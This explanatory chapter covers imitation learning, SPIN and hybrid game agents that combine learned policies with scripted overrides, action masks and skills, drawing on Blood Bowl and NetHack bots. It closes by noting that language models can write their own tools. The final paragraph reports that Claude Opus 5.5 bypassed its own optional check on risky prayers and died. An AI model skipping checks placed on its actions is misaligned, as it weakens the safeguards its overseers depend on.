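At the start of a round, SPIN changes the model in the same direction as behaviour cloning would. Later steps differ, but once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, it has nothing more to learn from them. The SPIN paper proves that training settles only at that point, and acknowledges that the human data therefore limit the model's performance. In its experiments, SPIN still improved models on a range of benchmarks, so a model can learn more from the same demonstrations with SPIN than with ordinary training.

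Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that SPIN is a form of *adversarial imitation learning*, in which one component learns to tell the teacher's behaviour from the student's and the student learns to remove the difference. They also point out that SPIN treats a human answer as better than the model's own even when it is worse. If we applied SPIN to the hold-at-20 script in Pig, it would treat "hold" as the better move with 78 points against an opponent's 99, no matter how often rolling won.

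Li and colleagues distinguish such methods from self-play in which a separate judge compares two of the model's answers. The judge can prefer an answer better than any demonstration, so the demonstrations no longer limit how good the model can become, although the model can learn the wrong things from the judge's mistakes. In a board game, the rules determine the winner, so the learner can improve on its teacher without anyone having to recognise a better move in advance.

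## What changes when hand-written rules make some of the decisions?

After self-play, Pezzotti improved MimicBot further without more training by writing rules that make some of its decisions. This turned it into a *hybrid agent*, which combines a learned policy with hand-written code. Such code can replace the policy's choice, remove options before the policy chooses, or carry out a long action the policy has selected.

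### Overrides and masks

A *scripted action* is a decision that a rule takes in place of the learned policy. Suppose a rule $\rho$ applies in a set of states $D$, and the policy $\pi$ makes all the other decisions. The performance difference lemma then gives the rule's effect on the expected return:

$$J(\text{hybrid})-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{hybrid}}\Big[\sum_{h:\,s_h\in D}\big(Q^\pi(s_h,\rho(s_h))-V^\pi(s_h)\big)\Big]$$

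$V^\pi$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the policy's own choices, so a rule helps wherever its action is better than the policy's *average* choice, even if another action would be better. Suppose that half the time a policy plays a move that wins 60% of games, and otherwise it plays a move that wins 40%. Its average is 50%, so a rule that always plays a 55% move would help. If later training taught the policy to find the better move nine times in ten, its average would rise to 58%, and the same rule would lower it to 55%.

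In Pig, one line of code can correct the worst mistake made by a clone of the hold-at-20 strategy. It stops the clone from holding short of 100 when the opponent has 99, so a clone trailing 78 to 99 keeps rolling.

An *action mask* removes some legal actions and leaves the policy to choose among the rest. Let $m(s,a)$ be 0 for a removed action and 1 for any other. The masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

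If three actions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the mask removes the last, the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The network outputs a number $z_a$ for each action $a$, and the program makes the probabilities proportional to $e^{z_a}$. MimicBot's program sets $z_a$ to $-\infty$ for both removed and illegal actions, which makes their probability zero.

Let $q$ be the total probability that the policy gave to the removed actions. If the policy makes every later decision as before, masking this one decision changes the expected return by

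$$q\,\big(\bar Q_{\text{kept}}-\bar Q_{\text{removed}}\big)$$

where each $\bar Q$ is an average weighted by the policy's probabilities. A mask therefore helps if the removed actions are worse on average than the others, and has little effect if the policy rarely chose them.

A mask can also lower the best result that training can reach, if optimal play needs an action the mask removes. Gotebot, a learned Blood Bowl bot from 2020, had a rule against "going for it", which means moving a piece beyond its normal allowance at a one-in-six risk of falling for each extra square. The rule prevents many needless turnovers. But if a runner is one square short of the end zone on the last turn, going for it scores five times in six, and a bot with this mask can never do it.

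### Routines as single actions

A programmer can also give the policy a scripted routine as one long action. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* uses the standard definition of such a routine, called an *option*, which has three parts: the situations in which it can start, a rule that picks each action while it runs, and a condition for stopping. The policy decides only when to start the routine. If routines last $k$ actions on average, the policy makes about $H/k$ decisions in a game instead of $H$. A robot's action chunks also reduce the number of decisions, but a scripted routine can react to each new observation while it runs.

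This is useful in NetHack, where throwing an object usually takes three keypresses: one to start the throw, one to select the object and one to choose the direction. The scripted bot AutoAscend treats the sequence as a single action. By contrast, Hambro and colleagues report that one of the neural networks given to competitors as a starting point often got stuck exploring menus.

The Blood Bowl software gained a similar routine in 2021. Until then, bots moved a piece one square at a time. According to Bot Bowl, the competition that MimicBot won that year, a bot can now choose any square the piece can reach as a single move, and the software finds a short and safe path to it.

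### MimicBot's rules

Pezzotti describes five rules:

| Decision | Rule | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Which die to use after a block | Knock the opponent down without causing a turnover, if possible | Scripted action |
| Whether to use a re-roll | Use one if the result would otherwise be a turnover | Scripted action |
| Where to place the ball at kick-off | Follow a fixed routine | Scripted action |
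| Whether to attempt a risky block | Remove the block if the chance of a turnover, before any re-roll, is above 70% | Mask |
| When the ball carrier may block | Remove the carrier's blocks while another piece can still block | Mask |

Choosing a die suits a hand-written rule because the dice have already landed and the best result is usually obvious. The network has to learn to make this choice from examples, and a single mistake can end the turn.

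The 70% limit is weak. On a Blood Bowl block die, one face knocks down the attacker, one knocks down both pieces, and the other four are safe for the attacker. If the attacker lacks the skill that protects against the second face, a one-die block causes a turnover a third of the time. When the attacker is weaker than the defender, the coach rolls two dice and the opponent chooses between them, so the risk is $1-(2/3)^2\approx56\%$. The opponent chooses from three dice only when the attacker is less than half as strong, and the risk is then $1-(2/3)^3\approx70.4\%$. Apart from blocks that also involve a dangerous move, the mask removes only these three-dice blocks. A competent network would rarely choose them, so this rule probably contributed little.

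The rule for the ball carrier changes the order of play. A carrier who falls while blocking loses the ball and the rest of the turn, so it is usually safer for the other pieces to block first. However, the carrier then cannot open a path for a team-mate by blocking early.

Pezzotti used some hand-written code from the beginning. He scripted the placing of the ball, partly to speed up training, and restricted the available actions when he trained the clone. The hybrid bots in his results combine the finished self-play network with further rules. They come in two versions, "Basic" and "Advanced", but the paper doesn't list the rules in each.

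### A larger gain than self-play

Each of MimicBot's stages played 300 games against its scripted teacher:

| Bot | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 61 | 99 | 140 | 0.37 | 0.32–0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 114 | 97 | 89 | 0.54 | 0.50–0.59 |
| After self-play | 126 | 97 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.54–0.63 |
| With basic rules | 181 | 74 | 45 | 0.73 | 0.68–0.77 |
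| With advanced rules | 188 | 77 | 35 | 0.76 | 0.72–0.79 |

The basic rules raised the score by about 0.15, compared with 0.04 for self-play. If the second entries for the versions before and after self-play are included, the gains are 0.16 for the rules and 0.05 for self-play. The rules therefore added three to four times as much as self-play, without any training, and about as much as the whole reinforcement learning stage.

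In a direct match, the basic hybrid won 155 games, drew 90 and lost 55 against the same network without the added rules, a score of 0.67 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.71). The two bots have identical weights, so this score isolates the effect of the rules. The self-play version had scored 0.61 against its predecessor.

The hybrids' lead over the script is also too large to come from one side having an advantage, because the better side scored only 0.57 when the script played itself.

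The rules improved both attack and defence. Against the script, the self-play version scored 0.96 touchdowns per game and conceded 0.73, while the basic hybrid scored 1.22 and conceded 0.47. Against the random player, the hybrid averaged 3.92 touchdowns, up from the self-play version's 3.18 and close to the script's 3.95. None of the five rules makes the bot bolder, so excessive caution is now a less likely explanation for the self-play version's low total against random opponents. The network was more probably losing turns through errors in simple decisions.

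The script may well make those decisions by rule too. If so, part of the gain came from recovering skill that the clone had failed to copy and that 12 million steps of reinforcement learning had not fully restored. A clone with the basic rules added would have helped test this, but Pezzotti does not report one.

The advanced rules show no clear benefit over the basic ones. The advanced version scored slightly higher against the script, but against the basic version it won 106 games, drew 90 and lost 104. The advanced version scored 0.70 against MimicBot before self-play, and the basic version scored 0.75.

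### Training with the rules in place

MimicBot's final network was trained without the added rules, which were applied only in play. This creates distribution shift, because the rules make the bot's turns last longer and its ball carrier block later, so it reaches positions that were rarer in training. The choices the network learned may also be less suitable once the rules are added. For example, avoiding risky moves makes sense for a policy that often wastes re-rolls, but some of those moves would become worthwhile if a rule used the re-rolls well.

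Pezzotti expects a bot trained with the rules to play better, because this mismatch would disappear. That is plausible, but he did not test it. The improvement in the table came despite the mismatch, so the rules may be able to improve play by more than the table shows.

To train with scripted actions, the program has to leave them out of the policy's loss, because the policy did not choose them. With a mask, it has to calculate the loss from the renormalised probabilities. The derivative of that loss then has a useful property. For a chosen action $a$ and any action $b$,

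$$\frac{\partial \log\pi_m(a\mid s)}{\partial z_b}=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi_m(b\mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the actions are the same and 0 otherwise. For a removed action, both terms are zero. The network spends no training on actions it cannot take, but it also learns nothing about them in those states. If the programmer later lifts the mask, the network's probabilities for these actions may be meaningless. A mask added only at playing time is easier to withdraw.

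OpenAI trained its Dota 2 bot with hand-written code making some of the decisions. The code set the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities, controlled the courier that delivers items, and chose which items to keep in reserve. The developers believed the bot might eventually play better if it learned these decisions too, but it beat the world champions in 2019 with them still scripted.

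### The Blood Bowl tournaments

Adding rules to a weak network isn't enough to beat a good script. There are examples in the Bot Bowl competition, where learned, scripted and search-based bots play each other, with ten games per pair.

At Bot Bowl I in 2019, two bots trained by reinforcement learning lost all 40 of their games against the two strongest entries, GrodBot and EvoGrod. GrodBot was a script, and EvoGrod was a version of it with 16 parameters tuned by an evolutionary algorithm. One of the reinforcement-learning bots drew all ten of its games against a random player.

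Gotebot, the earlier bot that had started with easier versions of the game, did better at Bot Bowl II in 2020. It also learned by self-play, and had two scripted rules: never go for it, and never end a turn while some pieces have not acted. It finished fourth of seven and won the machine learning prize, but could not win a game against any of the three scripted bots:

| Gotebot's opponent | Type | Wins | Draws | Losses |
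|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrod | Script | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| GrodBot MKII | Script | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Scripted Plus Bot | Script | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Sapling | Tree search | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Random player | – | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Giaobot | Learned | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Gotebot scored 0.08 against the three scripts. No version without its rules took part, so the rules may still have helped. But MimicBot's network was already scoring 0.58 against its teacher before Pezzotti added the final rules, which raised the score by 0.15. A gain of that size would have left Gotebot far behind the scripts.

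In 2021, MimicBot became the first bot with a learned policy to win Bot Bowl, finishing ahead of GrodBot in second place and the tree-search bot Dryad in third at Bot Bowl III. Minigrod, the previous year's winner, did not enter. All the bots could use the new single-action moves, which may have made the game easier to learn. The moves alone were not enough for a top-three place, since Goteboy, a learned bot with pre-training similar to Gotebot's, finished lower.

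| Year | Winner | Type of winner | Machine learning prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GrodBot | Script | – |
| 2020 | Minigrod | Script | Gotebot |
| 2021 | MimicBot | Learned policy with scripted rules | MimicBot |
| 2022 | Drefsante | Script | MotBot |
| 2023 | Drefsante | Script | Treeman |

Drefsante, written by Frederic Bair, won Bot Bowl IV in 2022 and Bot Bowl V in 2023. Ledoux, Parker and O’Connor call it a "rules-based system" in *Evolution of a Competitive Bot Bowl Agent Using Genetic Algorithms*. Its developer's blog, which includes Drefsante's *v.0.7 is Released!* (2024), supports this description, since it describes years of hand-made corrections and mentions no learning. Before each movement, the bot calculates its chance of scoring by every combination of running, handing off and passing that its code covers. It does this by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, such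 as a successful hand-off and the receiver's run to the end zone. It attempts one unusual play, in which a piece throws a team-mate, only if the result is above a fixed threshold or it is the last turn of the half.

These victories show that a script could still win after MimicBot's success, but not that Drefsante is stronger than MimicBot. The announcements for 2022 and 2023 don't mention MimicBot. Ten games per pair is also a small sample, since the score in an even match with 40% draws has a standard error of 0.12. Bair wrote after his first win that there were far too few games to tell which bot was best.

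The blog also says that adding a new hand-written behaviour can create a weakness in some other position. Bair added many automated tests to version 0.7 to catch such regressions. A learned policy can have the same problem, as when reinforcement learning erases skills that the learner rarely uses, but the programmer of a script can at least find the rule responsible and change it.

Tuning a script's numbers automatically has brought little improvement. Ledoux and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best versions of a program, to improve a scripted Blood Bowl bot. They first let it decide when to use re-rolls, with very little effect. They then let it set thresholds, such as the 94% chance of success that the script required for a "safe" block, and finally the order of actions. The best version did only marginally better than the original script, measured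 against the random player. Part of the problem was time, since each game took about 12 seconds and several had to be averaged to reduce the effect of luck. EvoGrod won one game, drew five and lost four against GrodBot, the bot it came from, then lost the final to it.

### A network inside a script

RAPH, which won the neural prize in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, was mostly a script. Hambro and colleagues describe it as a hybrid. Its top level goes through a list of skills in a fixed order and runs the first one that applies. The RAPH team wrote the skills for eating, exploring and managing the inventory by hand, and trained a network only for fighting, which earns most of the points.

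The fighting network chooses among 19 actions. Eight move the character or strike in a given direction, eight attack from a distance, and three are scripted routines for waiting, praying and writing a word that frightens monsters. The network receives features that the script calculates from its own map of the dungeon, so the network does not have to reconstruct that map from the screen.

The team trained the network by joining together the parts of each game in which a hostile monster was in view. The program ran the scripted skills in between and left them out of the training data. The network therefore learned with the rules already in place, as Pezzotti recommends, and trained on the kinds of fights the script would lead it into.

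AutoAscend's median score was still nearly three times RAPH's, and scripts took the first three places overall. Piterbarg and colleagues report a more than fourfold advantage for scripts, perhaps because they compared scripts with agents that rely less on hand-written skills. RAPH's result does not show how much its network contributed, because there is no version with a scripted fighting routine to compare it with.

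Hambro and colleagues suggest that scripts did so well because programmers could easily write a strategy, such as finding a particular town, and tell the bot when to use it. Reinforcement learning struggles to discover such long plans because the game has many actions and few rewards. AutoAscend's team suggested a hybrid in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning would replace their hand-written scores for the 34 combat actions, while the script would still decide everything else.

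*LuckyMera* (Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of design into a general framework for NetHack. Each skill, whether code or a neural network, checks whether it can run in the current state, and the agent carries out the available skill with the highest priority. The default order puts praying, frightening monsters and running away before fighting, and the agent explores only when it is safe. A programmer can change the order in a configuration file.

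An agent built this way scored well enough to place among the top six in the 2021 competition, probably mainly because of its hand-written skills. Quarantiello and colleagues considered the full game too difficult for current reinforcement learning, so they trained their example networks on two small tasks and then added general rules about the game to improve them.

### Language models that call scripted skills

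A language model can take the opposite role, choosing the strategy while scripts carry it out. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* introduces CodeHack, a library of 78 hand-written skills for NetHack, such as exploring, fighting at close range and picking up armour. A skill ends when its task is done or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health.

The paper compares agents that choose individual game commands, agents that choose only skills, and agents that can choose either. All of them use the same code to keep track of the map and inventory. The table shows averages over 14 language models, without any training on the game:

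| Available actions | Score | Deepest dungeon level | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 84 | 1.19 | $4.35 |
| Commands and skills | 291 | 2.79 | $1.36 |
| Skills only | 318 | 2.88 | $0.59 |

Agents with skills played better and were cheaper to run, because code carries out many steps without calling the model. With skills, GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games, compared with 3% when it chose every command itself.

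Two smaller models then learned by reinforcement learning, with the change in the game score as the reward:

| Model | Available actions | Score before → after | Dungeon level before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commands only | 22 → 203 | 1.08 → 1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Commands and skills | 79 → 477 | 1.48 → 4.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skills only | 178 → 550 | 2.48 → 4.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Commands only | 36 → 335 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
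| Qwen-3.5-4B | Commands and skills | 92 → 613 | 1.81 → 4.97 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills only | 216 → 675 | 2.45 → 5.51 |

The paper emphasises that the average gain in depth was 7.2 times larger with skills than with commands. The average gain in score, which the models trained on, was only 1.7 times larger. Each learner also received the same number of updates, but a skill can contain many commands, so the learners with skills may have seen much more of the game. However, they improved faster for the same amount of training time too.

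Cloning was a useful starting point here too. Both models first learned to imitate the skill choices of a larger language model in 1,024 games. Reinforcement learning then took Llama to 831 points and Qwen to 1,016, about 50% more than without the imitation stage. Both scores are still low for NetHack and far below AutoAscend's.

Allowing only skills is a kind of mask, because it removes every individual command. This is a problem when the library lacks a skill the agent needs. In one game, a guard told GPT-5's character to drop its gold. No skill could do that, so an agent limited to skills could not have complied. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with individual commands, walked out and went back to using skills. When the researchers removed whole groups of skills, performance generally fell less for agents that could also use commands than for those limited to skills.

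In the full library, though, access to commands gave no overall advantage. It required more than twice the resources, and after reinforcement learning the agents with only skills had slightly higher average scores. Having only skills lowers the best performance an agent can reach, but these agents were probably still too weak for that to matter.

### Agents that write their own rules

Human programmers wrote all the rules described so far, but in *Agent Plasticity* language models write them. The model's weights stay fixed, but after every ten games of NetHack it reviews what happened and revises a collection of Python tools, written strategies and notes for use in later games. The researchers repeated this 40 times with six models and tested every revision on new games.

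Writing rules raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from about 2,000 points to about 6,000. The other five models had the same opportunities to revise their tools but showed no reliable improvement. For example, Claude Opus 5 rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420.

Rules that a model writes for itself can fail for the same reasons as rules written by people. In the board game Go, Claude Opus 5 improved considerably until an error in a tool it had written made its results drop sharply. In chess, the models with the least improvement often had a relevant tool or note but did not use it. More successful models used theirs but still made mistakes, because the tools were inadequate or the models applied them badly.

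An agent can sometimes ignore its own rules. Claude Opus 5.5 bypassed its program's check on risky prayers and died. It could do this because using the check was optional. MimicBot's network cannot ignore its rules, because its masks set the probability of a forbidden action to zero before the bot chooses.
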